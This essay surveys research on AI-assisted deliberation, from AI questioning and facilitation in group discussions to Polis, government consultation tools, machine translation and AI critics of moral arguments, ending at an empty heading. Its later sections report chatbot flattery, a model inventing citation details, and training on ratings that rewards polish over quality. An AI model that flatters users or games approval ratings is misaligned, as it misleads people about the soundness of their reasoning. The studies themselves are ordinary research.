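The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. If this argumentative theory is right, someone who thinks about a question alone will mostly collect reasons for what they already believe, because nobody is there to object. In a group that disagrees, each person still argues for their own side, but the others look for mistakes. Enríquez and colleagues rely on the same theory when they argue that having to justify a view to others makes citizens reflect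 on it.

The theory predicts that asking people to reflect alone before a meeting will do little good and may harden their opinions. An AI that asks them questions might work better, because they would have to justify their opinions to it.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three randomly assigned activities. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote answers to questions about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest discussed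 the same questions with an AI.

The AI had instructions to stay neutral, keep to two or three sentences and avoid praising or challenging the person's position. It could ask how a policy would work in practice or raise one consideration on the other side. If someone wanted a fact, it suggested looking it up. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

### Scoring a discussion

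Li and colleagues measured the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists originally developed for parliamentary debates. It scores each relevant message on seven features. One participant wrote only "I'm against it" about a policy. Another accepted that live facial recognition had advantages but thought that scanning everyone in public went too far. This person suggested letting police search recorded images after a crime, with a warrant, which would do the same job without constant surveillance. A reasonable scorer might mark the two remarks like this:

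| Feature | Possible score | "I'm against it" | The warrant proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to other people's points | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives reasons that support the demand | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeals to the common good | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respects the groups affected | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respects other people's proposals | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respects opposing arguments | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
| Looks for agreement | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
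| Total | 0–15 | 3 | 11 |

The weak remark gets three points just for being neutral. On the scale for the common good, for example, a remark scores 0 if it appeals to one group's interests, 1 if it mentions neither a group's interests nor the common good, and 2 if it explicitly appeals to everyone's good or to that of the worst off.

A group's score is the average over its relevant messages. The index doesn't measure whether what people say is true, so the second remark would still get 11 even if searches with a warrant caught far fewer criminals than live scanning does.

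### Better discussions, mostly in divided groups

Groups whose members talked to the AI scored higher than groups that watched the video (d = 0.31) and groups that wrote their reflections (d = 0.27). About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The gains were only 0.23 and 0.19 points on an index that runs to about 15, so most people would probably not notice the difference in a single conversation. Written reflection had almost no effect compared with the video (d = 0.05).

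The benefit appeared mainly in the 303 groups that had members on both sides of the question, where the AI groups beat the video groups by d = 0.38. In the other 88 groups, the difference was d = 0.04. This fits the argumentative theory, since people who already agree have little to argue about. But the estimate from the 88 groups is imprecise, and chance could explain the gap between the two results.

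Google's Gemma 4, the language model that had asked the questions, also did the scoring. People who had just talked to Gemma might have picked up ways of writing that Gemma rates highly. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and found a correlation of 0.88 at group level. Human raters also scored 108 of the messages, and their totals had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's on the messages that both counted as relevant. Agreement was much weaker on some features, with a correlation of only 0.05 for respect towards affected groups. The results would be more convincing if people who didn't know which groups had used the AI had scored all the discussions.

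The AI also changed what people thought of their opponents, but mostly in the short term. Before the discussion, people who had used it reported a slightly better understanding of the other side's reasons than people in the other two conditions (d of about 0.16). Afterwards, the AI and video groups did not differ significantly in their attitudes. The AI groups kept only small advantages over the writing groups, in empathy for opponents and in how prepared people felt. Li and colleagues suggest that talking to the AI gave people some of the benefit of a discussion in advance, and that the others caught up once they had a real one.

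Opinions followed a similar pattern. Before the discussion, about 30% of the AI users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions had shifted by about the same amount in all three conditions. This is mildly reassuring about manipulation, since the AI seems to have affected when people changed their minds more than how much.

Written reflection worked roughly as Mercier and Sperber would expect. It left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did (d = 0.14), even though they became less confident that they understood the policy. The AI did better without acting as an opponent, so people may benefit from having to explain themselves to someone, even someone who doesn't argue back.

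The Habermas Machine is harder to fit into the theory. Its users changed their minds without arguing with each other, but they had to criticise a statement they hadn't written, which, according to the theory, people are good at. The experiment measured how much they agreed, not how well they reasoned, so we can't tell from it whether a live argument would have worked better.

### Finding the best answer

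Other researchers have put AI facilitators into the conversation itself, sometimes on tasks with a correct answer. The usual task is a "hidden profile", in which each member has only some of the facts and the group can find the best option only by sharing them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Scoring each good fact as +1 and each bad one as −1 gave the best city 6 points and the runner-up 2, but each member's own facts made the runner-up look best.

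The experiment had 1,475 participants in 281 groups. An AI facilitator based on GPT-4o encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of the pros and cons. Groups with this facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups without one, out of a possible 30 (d = 0.61). Every member contributed something new in 61% of groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without it. But only 23% of the AI-assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI-assisted groups had just added up the points for the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly.

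Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested an AI facilitator in an experiment with 138 groups of three, who had to pick the strongest of three job candidates. The facilitator used GPT-5 and wasn't given the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt quiet members, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Groups chose correctly 56.5% of the time with the facilitator and 32.6% without it. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy, though people liked the public version more.

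The newer model and the AI's tendency to argue for other candidates may each explain part of the improvement. The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, whereas members of the city groups began with the same wrong favourite. Scoring differed too. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, while Alsobay and colleagues required only a majority. The facilitator made unanimous votes much more common, so some of the gain could have come from persuading a lone dissenter in groups where a majority already favoured the best candidate.

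### Facilitators that influence the result

A facilitator can shift a group's decision without anyone intending it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but most groups already agreed closely, so there was little room for improvement.

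But groups with one of the AI facilitators gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups without AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI sometimes repeated an unusual proposal in its summaries, making the proposal seem more important than it was. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and looked at nine charities, so other groups might not show the same shift. If they do, then even a tool with no goals of its own can affect how a group divides its money through what it repeats.

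Participants preferred having an AI facilitator and often said that it made the discussion more inclusive. But members' message counts were just as unequal with the AI as without it. Organisers who relied on satisfaction surveys would have wrongly concluded that the tool had made participation more equal.

Adding arguments to a discussion has also had mixed results. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,786 and 2,611 people discussed whether to use AI in healthcare. Three times in ten minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from 66 experts and introduced one that was missing. In the first experiment, groups with the bot discussed 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 without it. Since the bot added three arguments, much of this gain could be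 people replying to them. Participation didn't become more balanced, and in the second experiment people thought the discussion represented different views less well when the bot took part.

### Testing the conclusions

To find out whether better discussion leads to better conclusions, researchers would have to measure both in the same groups. They could ask groups to predict the still-unpublished results of policy trials. Some groups would talk to a questioning AI first, some would use the Habermas Machine and some would have an ordinary discussion. Others wouldn't talk at all, and the researchers would average their private answers. This condition matters because averaging takes little effort and often works well, so discussion that produces no better predictions adds nothing to accuracy.

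Such a trial would need to be large. If better discussion improves accuracy at the rate assumed earlier for intelligence reports (a correlation of 0.3), the gain Li and colleagues found would raise accuracy by only about 0.09 standard deviations. A trial would need about 1,800 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and theirs had about 130. Fewer groups might be enough if each answered many questions, because that would make its accuracy score more reliable.

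Many questions that groups deliberate about, such as whether to reduce the prison population, depend partly on values and have no answer to check. Researchers could still plant a false claim in one member's briefing and see whether the others catch it. They could also withhold a strong objection until a week after the discussion, then ask everyone to vote again. If most members changed sides after hearing an objection they could have thought of themselves, they probably hadn't considered the question very well. If most held firm, they might have thought of the objection already or might just be stubborn, and asking them to answer it in writing would help to tell which.

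## Can AI carry deliberation across large numbers of people and many languages?

If each person speaks for two minutes, hearing everyone once would take nearly seven hours in an assembly of 200 and 11 days without a break in a town of 8,000. Enríquez and colleagues put the usual size of a citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people. Governments can reach thousands more by inviting written comments, but the commenters rarely respond to one another, and officials have to read many comments that repeat the same points. Software could ease this trade-off by having people vote on each other's statements, or by using language models to read what they write.

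### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis is open-source software from the Computational Democracy Project. An organiser posts short statements on a topic, and participants agree, disagree or pass on each one. They can add statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but can't reply to anyone else's. Suppose six people vote on three statements about the taxi company Uber:

| Person | Private drivers should be free to work for Uber | Only licensed taxis should carry paying passengers | Every paid driver should have passenger insurance |
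|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | Pass | Agree |
| 4 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 5 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 6 | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes how Polis turns votes like these into groups. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average for that statement, places everyone on a flat map so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this example, people 1 to 3 form one group and people 4 to 6 form the other.

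To find common ground, Polis estimates each group's support for a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) and multiplies these estimates, so, as with Community Notes, a large group can't prevail by numbers alone. The statement on insurance scores 4/5 × 3/5 = 0.48, while the one on freedom for private drivers scores 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.16. If 300 more supporters of private drivers joined the first group, 99% of participants would agree with that statement, but its score would rise only to about 0.2.

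The opinion groups that Polis reports are less reliable than they appear. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the software always looks for between two and five groups, so a town that agrees about nearly everything will still tend to appear divided. Polis reported exactly two groups in about 75% of the conversations. It also builds each new grouping on the previous one as votes come in. When Gelauff regrouped people using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

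Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next, and its formula favours statements that others have agreed with. A statement that all ten voters accepted gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise equal one that all ten rejected. Some of the agreement Polis finds may come from this preference. A programming error switched it off between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could check by comparing conversations from before the error with those held during it.

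### What happened to Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a project that consulted the Taiwanese public about new laws. *UberX consultation* (archive.tw, 2015) records a meeting on 27 August 2015 at which officials from several ministries discussed how to regulate Uber. The consultation led to rule changes, and in early 2017 Uber agreed to work through local car-rental firms.

The agreement lasted about two years. As AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020) recounts, taxi companies complained that Uber was running a taxi service under rental rules and undercutting their prices. Both main parties expected a close presidential election in 2020 and didn't want to anger a politically powerful industry. In 2019 the transport ministry ruled that rental firms could charge only by the hour or day, which forced Uber into a government taxi programme. Uber's fares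 then rose almost to those of ordinary taxis.

AmCham represents American businesses, so its sympathy for Uber is unsurprising, and the taxi companies had a reasonable complaint. But sceptics who blame incentives would predict the reversal. Passengers each lost a little from higher fares, while taxi companies had a lot to gain and kept pressing after the consultation.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance* credits vTaiwan with helping more than 20 legislative reviews, so its influence extended beyond the Uber case. Volunteers now run the project without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

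### A million votes in Kentucky

Polis leaves organisers with thousands of statements to read. In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, gave that job to Sensemaker, a language-model tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. The county had asked residents what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. In *We Asked. You answered*, What Could BG Be? reports that 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes over 33 days, or about 131 each. Sensemaker sorted their ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives the number of ideas as 3,940.

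Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting attracts about 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. PBS put participation in the consultation at about 10% of Bowling Green's residents, but the consultation covered the whole county, which has around 150,000 people, so participation was closer to 5%. Participants also chose to take part, so their views may differ from their neighbours'.

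The results went to volunteer groups that were already planning for the county's growth. The *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (BG 2050, 2026) lists the nine priorities the groups presented to the county on April 30, 2026. One of them includes developing the riverfront. In *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that this idea had received more than 80% positive feedback.

It's hard to tell how much the votes mattered. The volunteer groups had been meeting since 2024, supplied some of the statements the consultation started with, and combined the results with their own ideas, so the riverfront might have made the list anyway.

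A separate BG 2050 analysis (2026), written for the county's 2027 development plan, sorts ideas into those with broad support, those most groups dislike and those that divide people. Residents disliked branding the town as an "AI capital" and strongly opposed more roadside billboards. If the final plan drops something that local leaders wanted but residents voted down, that will be better evidence that residents influenced the plan than the inclusion of a popular riverfront.

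A national version, "We the People", tries to avoid self-selection. Its organisers chose about 2,500 Americans at random, five from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide*.

### What summaries leave out

A language model can read all the responses and summarize them in one step. It can also work in stages, first proposing themes for people to correct and then marking which themes appear in each response. Working in stages is slower, but people can check any response against the themes the model assigned to it.

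*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries that 18 models each wrote in one step. Another model, trained on people's ratings, scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. On a question about tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans than for everyone else. On an open question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers divided opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

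These gaps are small and the scoring is rough, since the scoring model's ratings correlated only about 0.48 with people's. Summaries also improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, after which extra opinions made little difference. This result may matter more for large consultations, and it is discouraging for a county with thousands of ideas to summarise.

Leaving out an unusual response is often sensible, as with the person in the study who used AI to help ferment kombucha. But counting how often a point appears can't distinguish a trivial response from an important one. In the earlier example of gene-drive mosquitoes, the comment that people would lose their immunity to malaria might have come from only one nurse and still been the most important one the government received.

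*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses having a model work out how common each view is before it writes a summary. This can help large models cover minority opinions but is less reliable with small models. The method would also give the nurse's comment a count of one.

A summary can mention every view and still bias its readers. If 60% of residents want a stadium, "most residents want a stadium" and "residents are split over a stadium" are both accurate, but they could lead a council to different decisions. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving officials the vote counts with the summary. They could also measure the effect of wording by giving different accurate summaries to different officials and comparing their decisions.

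### Reading consultations for the British government

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. In its Consult tool, a language model proposes themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns themes to each response.

Evaluators measure Consult's agreement with people using an F1 score, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. Suppose a reviewer finds themes A and C in a response, and Consult finds only A. Consult's precision is 1 because the only theme it found was correct, and its recall is 0.5 because it found one of the two themes. F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The table shows average F1 scores for Consult and for a similar tool at the Department for Transport.

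| Consultation | Tool and reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | – |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport, reviewers worked separately | 0.75 | – |
| Transport, reviewers corrected the tool | 0.93 | – |

In the disability benefits test, the largest of these, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the reviewers began with Consult's answers on the screen and typically spent 19 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted some doubtful answers.

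In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool scored 0.75 against people who hadn't seen its answers and 0.93 against people who were correcting them. The gap suggests how much seeing the answers first could influence people's judgments, but the two tests used different questions, which may explain part of it. The 0.75 is probably the fairer figure, and it's respectable, since people also disagree about which themes a response contains.

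The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, in the water consultation, the AI tool Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is misleading because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

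Consult also missed themes more often than it invented them. Reviewers of the disability responses added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. These changes barely affected the ranking of the most common themes. But the ranking test excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses, so on a question with 5,000 responses, it would have excluded a point that 200 people made. The transport tool does search for rare themes separately, and labels them "golden insights".

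The savings are large. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government says this helped it decide faster to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. That is evidence of a faster decision, but ministers might well have made the same one after reading the responses by hand.

Use of these tools is growing. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (February 2026) described tests on consultations about local development. Consult had a waiting list by July, and the government plans to offer it to all departments in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026).

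### Deliberating in many languages

The Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021 and 2022, brought together 800 people chosen by lot from across the European Union. They met in four panels of 200, with interpretation between the EU's 24 official languages. Other Europeans could read and comment on each other's ideas on a website that used machine translation. The conference produced 49 proposals, and the European Parliament later called for treaty changes to carry out some of them.

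The panels are good evidence that people without a common language can agree on recommendations, but weaker evidence that AI can help them do so, because professional interpreters handled the live discussion. AI interpretation could make such meetings much cheaper, since 24 languages involve 552 combinations of speaker's and listener's language (24 × 23). Enríquez and colleagues also hope that language models will adapt difficult wording for people with different levels of literacy.

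Translation systems learn from existing text, so they generally work better between English and Spanish than between Maltese and Irish, which have less of it. Many also translate through English, so errors can enter at two steps. Suppose each step preserves the point of a remark 98% of the time for widely spoken languages and 90% of the time for less common ones. After two steps, the point would survive about 96% of the time between speakers of widely spoken languages, but only 81% of the time between speakers of less common ones. The same people would be misunderstood in meeting after meeting, and others might think their arguments are weaker than they are.

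A fluent translation can still change the meaning of a moral claim. The German word "Schuld" can mean either guilt or debt, so a statement that rich countries owe poor ones a debt for past pollution could sound more like an accusation in German. If German speakers rejected it and English speakers accepted it, the two groups would appear in Polis to have different values, when they had voted on different claims. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models lean towards Western cultural values, which could affect the words a model uses when there is no exact equivalent.

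Organisers could check for this problem by randomly splitting bilingual participants into two halves and asking each half to vote on the statement in a different language. If the halves voted differently, the wording would be the likely cause. A note explaining both meanings might then work better than searching for the perfect word.

### Wider consultation and wiser consultation

Bowling Green's consultation involved many more people than a town hall meeting, but that doesn't automatically make its conclusions wiser. Extra participants add little precision, for example, because a random sample of 1,000 people can already estimate support for a proposal to within about three percentage points, and 8,000 volunteers may give a worse estimate.

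A large consultation is much more likely than a small one to include someone with rare knowledge. Suppose one resident in 1,000 knows that a proposed building site floods. A random assembly of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while a random group of 8,000 is almost certain to. This is probably the best reason to think that wider consultation can be wiser, but it helps only if the warning reaches decision-makers. Moderators, voting formulas and summaries can each lose it, and the British evaluations concentrated on common themes.

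The people taking part also need time to learn from one another. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which participants in organised deliberations gained factual knowledge and reconsidered their opinions, but those participants had briefings and long discussions. In Gelauff's Polis conversations, the median first visit lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes, and fewer than one in ten participants are known to have come back.

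Austria combined the two approaches in 2022. Its national climate assembly met over six weekends, while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into it. This makes sense because thousands of people can raise points that a smaller group then has time to examine. To find out whether the wider consultation improves the assembly's judgment, organisers could run several assemblies on the same question, give the consultation's results to only half of them, and check whether those assemblies caught serious problems, such as the flooding, more often than the others did.

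## Can AI criticism improve moral and philosophical reasoning?

People mostly have to catch moral mistakes by argument. An assembly that ignores a flood warning will learn of its mistake when it floods, but if it adopts a bad moral principle, it may never get such clear evidence that it was wrong. An AI critic could help with that argument while remaining a bounded tool.

### What a critic could do

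The simplest use of AI criticism is finding inconsistencies. Suppose a minister justifies climate spending by its benefits to people living 300 years from now, but approves a nuclear waste store that will leak in 200 years, arguing that "nobody can plan that far ahead". An AI tool given both statements could prompt the minister to explain why the two cases differ. It could also supply the best objection to a policy, which advisers may be too polite to mention, or test a general principle against unusual cases.

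Recovering neglected positions is harder. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* argues that language models are better suited to organising existing philosophy than to producing good new philosophy by themselves. But a model learns most about the positions its training texts repeat most often, and those are seldom the neglected ones. News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) objects that language models handle primary sources badly, and philosophers who want to understand Descartes have to read what he wrote. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) asked Claude to find a couplet from a famous epic poem. Claude named the wrong works, then invented line numbers once it had the right one. A tool that searched a library and displayed the passage itself would avoid many of these errors.

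### A principle about future people

Testing a principle against cases is the most philosophical of these jobs. Suppose the minister believes that one choice is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. A critic might offer this case, with invented welfare scores:

| Policy | People alive now | People born more than a century from now |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve a resource | 70 each | 1 million people at 80 each |
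| Deplete it | 71 each | 1 million different people at 50 each |

Over a century, the policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. The people born under depletion have lives well worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Depletion is therefore worse for nobody, and the minister's principle implies that it is no worse at all. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous.

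Parfit's repair is to say that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Depletion is then worse because people at 50 are worse off than people at 80, no matter who they are. This repair is better than just adding an exception for policies about natural resources, which would fail as soon as the critic described a similar case in medicine.

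The critic could then change the numbers so that depletion led to 2 million people at 50. The revised principle would give no answer. The minister could add up everyone's welfare instead, but would then have to judge 100 million people at a welfare of 1, with lives barely worth living, as better than 1 million people at 80. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. The minister might sensibly keep the revised principle and accept that it applies only when the number of people stays the same.

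That is progress, but it depends on the minister finding it unbelievable that depletion is no worse. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that kind of conclusion, so a critic can't refute him by describing the case again.

### How good are the objections?

In a 2025 study by the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". But the participants were judging how the advice came across, and bad advice can still make a good impression.

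Philosophers have judged AI criticism less favorably. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had one copy of a model give counterexamples to a definition and another revise it, repeatedly, for 20 concepts such as friendship and lying. To the definition "a game is an activity done for fun", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. All five human raters (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this counterexample. Across 60 counterexamples, the raters accepted an average of 32%, while Opus accepted 60%.

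In the published counts, a human rater agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A user could therefore let the model discard bad objections but would need to check the ones it keeps. The raters are an imperfect standard too, since pairs of raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the items.

The early objections were the best. Opus, applying a generous standard, judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. In longer chains that mixed three older models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, while their rated accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The repairs tended to add exceptions, as the minister's lazy repair did. Asking for two or three objections and then stopping seems wiser than continuing the exchange.

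Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested whether models can judge criticism. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments about ethics, the mind, politics and other subjects, and experts scored each one from 0 to 1. One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
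2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05, because reporting somebody's moral belief isn't making a moral claim, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The good objection is to the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones.

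GPT-5, the best model tested, came fairly close to the experts at scoring critiques. On 209 critiques, its scores had an average error of 0.208 against the main rater's, compared with 0.139 for a second expert. A model could have achieved some of that accuracy by recognising whether a human or a model wrote each critique, because most model-written critiques were weak and most long human ones were strong.

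Letting models "think" for longer before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this ability mainly on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. The result is evidence against Finnveden's hope that methods proven on checkable questions will also work in philosophy, though the models date from 2025.

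### Judges who change their standards

Philosophers' general opinions of AI are harder to interpret. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), 21 professional philosophers told interviewers they didn't find the models useful, partly because the models lacked stable beliefs, curiosity and initiative. Better models might fix some of these problems, but bounded tools are designed to lack initiative.

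Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also defined more sharply what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what AI's reasoning lacked, or they may have changed their standard because AI was starting to meet it. Either way, a panel's score from 2023 isn't comparable with one from 2026.

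The *AI Philosophy Competition* will provide newer evidence at the end of January 2027. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI to judges including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) points out that the panel leans towards technical philosophy, where language models might do better. The contest also has no human-written essays for comparison.

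A new prize in the philosophy of mind comes closer to a fair test. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that entrants may use AI or not, and must remove anything that would reveal whether they did. But entrants choose whether to use AI, so those who use it may be better or worse philosophers than those who don't.

### What consulting an AI does to people

Philosophers already use AI a good deal. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some referees submit AI-written reports. None of this shows whether AI improves anyone's reasoning.

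There is little direct evidence on moral judgment, and it is not very encouraging. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They then showed one answer or the other to 767 Americans. Participants' own judgments moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Advice like this would make users' judgments less consistent with one another, and most users wouldn't notice its influence.

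In the group-discussion experiment, the AI that asked questions improved people's understanding of opposing reasons only briefly. On a reasoning test, AI advice raised people's confidence even in wrong answers.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose argument Daily Nous reproduces, suggests why people might feel they understand more than they do. Agreeing with a text while reading it is very different from writing one, he argues, because a reader can passively accept a word that is only roughly right. He also thinks a human expert's authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention. When a tool produces a hundred objections in a minute, readers have no such evidence about which few deserve their time.

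### Flattery

Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, which is a serious fault in a critic. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice. They then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were afterward about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who got a less flattering one. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better.

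If an AI critic flatters its users, its approval is little evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and a critic approves 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only 61%. If it approved just 20% of the bad ones, the probability would rise to 83%. Users can partly protect themselves by presenting the argument as somebody else's, or by asking for the strongest case against it without saying which side they are on.

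### The missing check

Philosophy has no agreed test like the ones companies can use to train AI models in mathematics and forecasting. They can reward mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, and they can score forecasts against what happened.

Some developers are trying to apply the mathematicians' test to philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that already processes about two billion tokens a day. It records the premises, sources and objections behind each answer and checks some arguments with the proof checker Lean. But Lean would also accept the minister's original argument, which is that a choice is worse only when it is worse for somebody, and depletion is worse for nobody, so depletion is no worse. Every step is valid, and the whole dispute is about the first premise.

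*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) reports the same limit in the sciences, where formal checking leaves the sensitive decisions to the choice of assumptions and the translation into formal language. A person still has to approve each assumption, and in philosophy deciding which ones to approve is most of the work.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this problem for years, fears that AI will be worse at philosophy than at almost everything else. In a 2024 post he compared philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time drew badly even when they drew everything else well. Nobody can explain what makes philosophical reasoning good, so developers don't know what to reward. This could create the gap Finnveden fears between building technology and understanding it.

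Developers can fall back on rewarding arguments that people approve of, but this may mostly produce polish. Suppose a reader's rating is the sum of an argument's quality and its polish, which vary independently, and polish has four times the variance of quality. If a developer generates 100 arguments and keeps the one with the highest rating, a fifth of its rating advantage over the average argument will come from quality and four-fifths from polish.

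Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people too much. The company thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

### The prize essays

The 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, which drew 90 entries, was partly meant to find a way around this problem. Chris Leong won $4,000 for essays comparing four ways to make an AI wise, according to AI Impacts. Developers could train it to imitate people they consider wise, optimise it using human demonstrations and feedback, build it on a theory of what wisdom is, or have it offer decision-makers assorted wise principles and anecdotes. The first option requires developers to know who is wise, and the second has the problem of polish.

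Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for an essay suggesting that people build more datasets of skills that wisdom needs, such as spotting errors and misleading statements. One judge complained that the essay never asked whether more data can improve wisdom. The critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected are roughly the kind of dataset Recchia proposed, and the results suggest that models can at least get closer to expert judgment.

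Manley, another judge, also worried about trusting an AI's insights when nobody can see the reasoning behind them. An AI critic has an advantage over an oracle here, because users can inspect the reasoning in its objections. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. That problem is less pressing if people keep the final decision, although a biased critic could still influence it.

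### Substitutes for a proof checker

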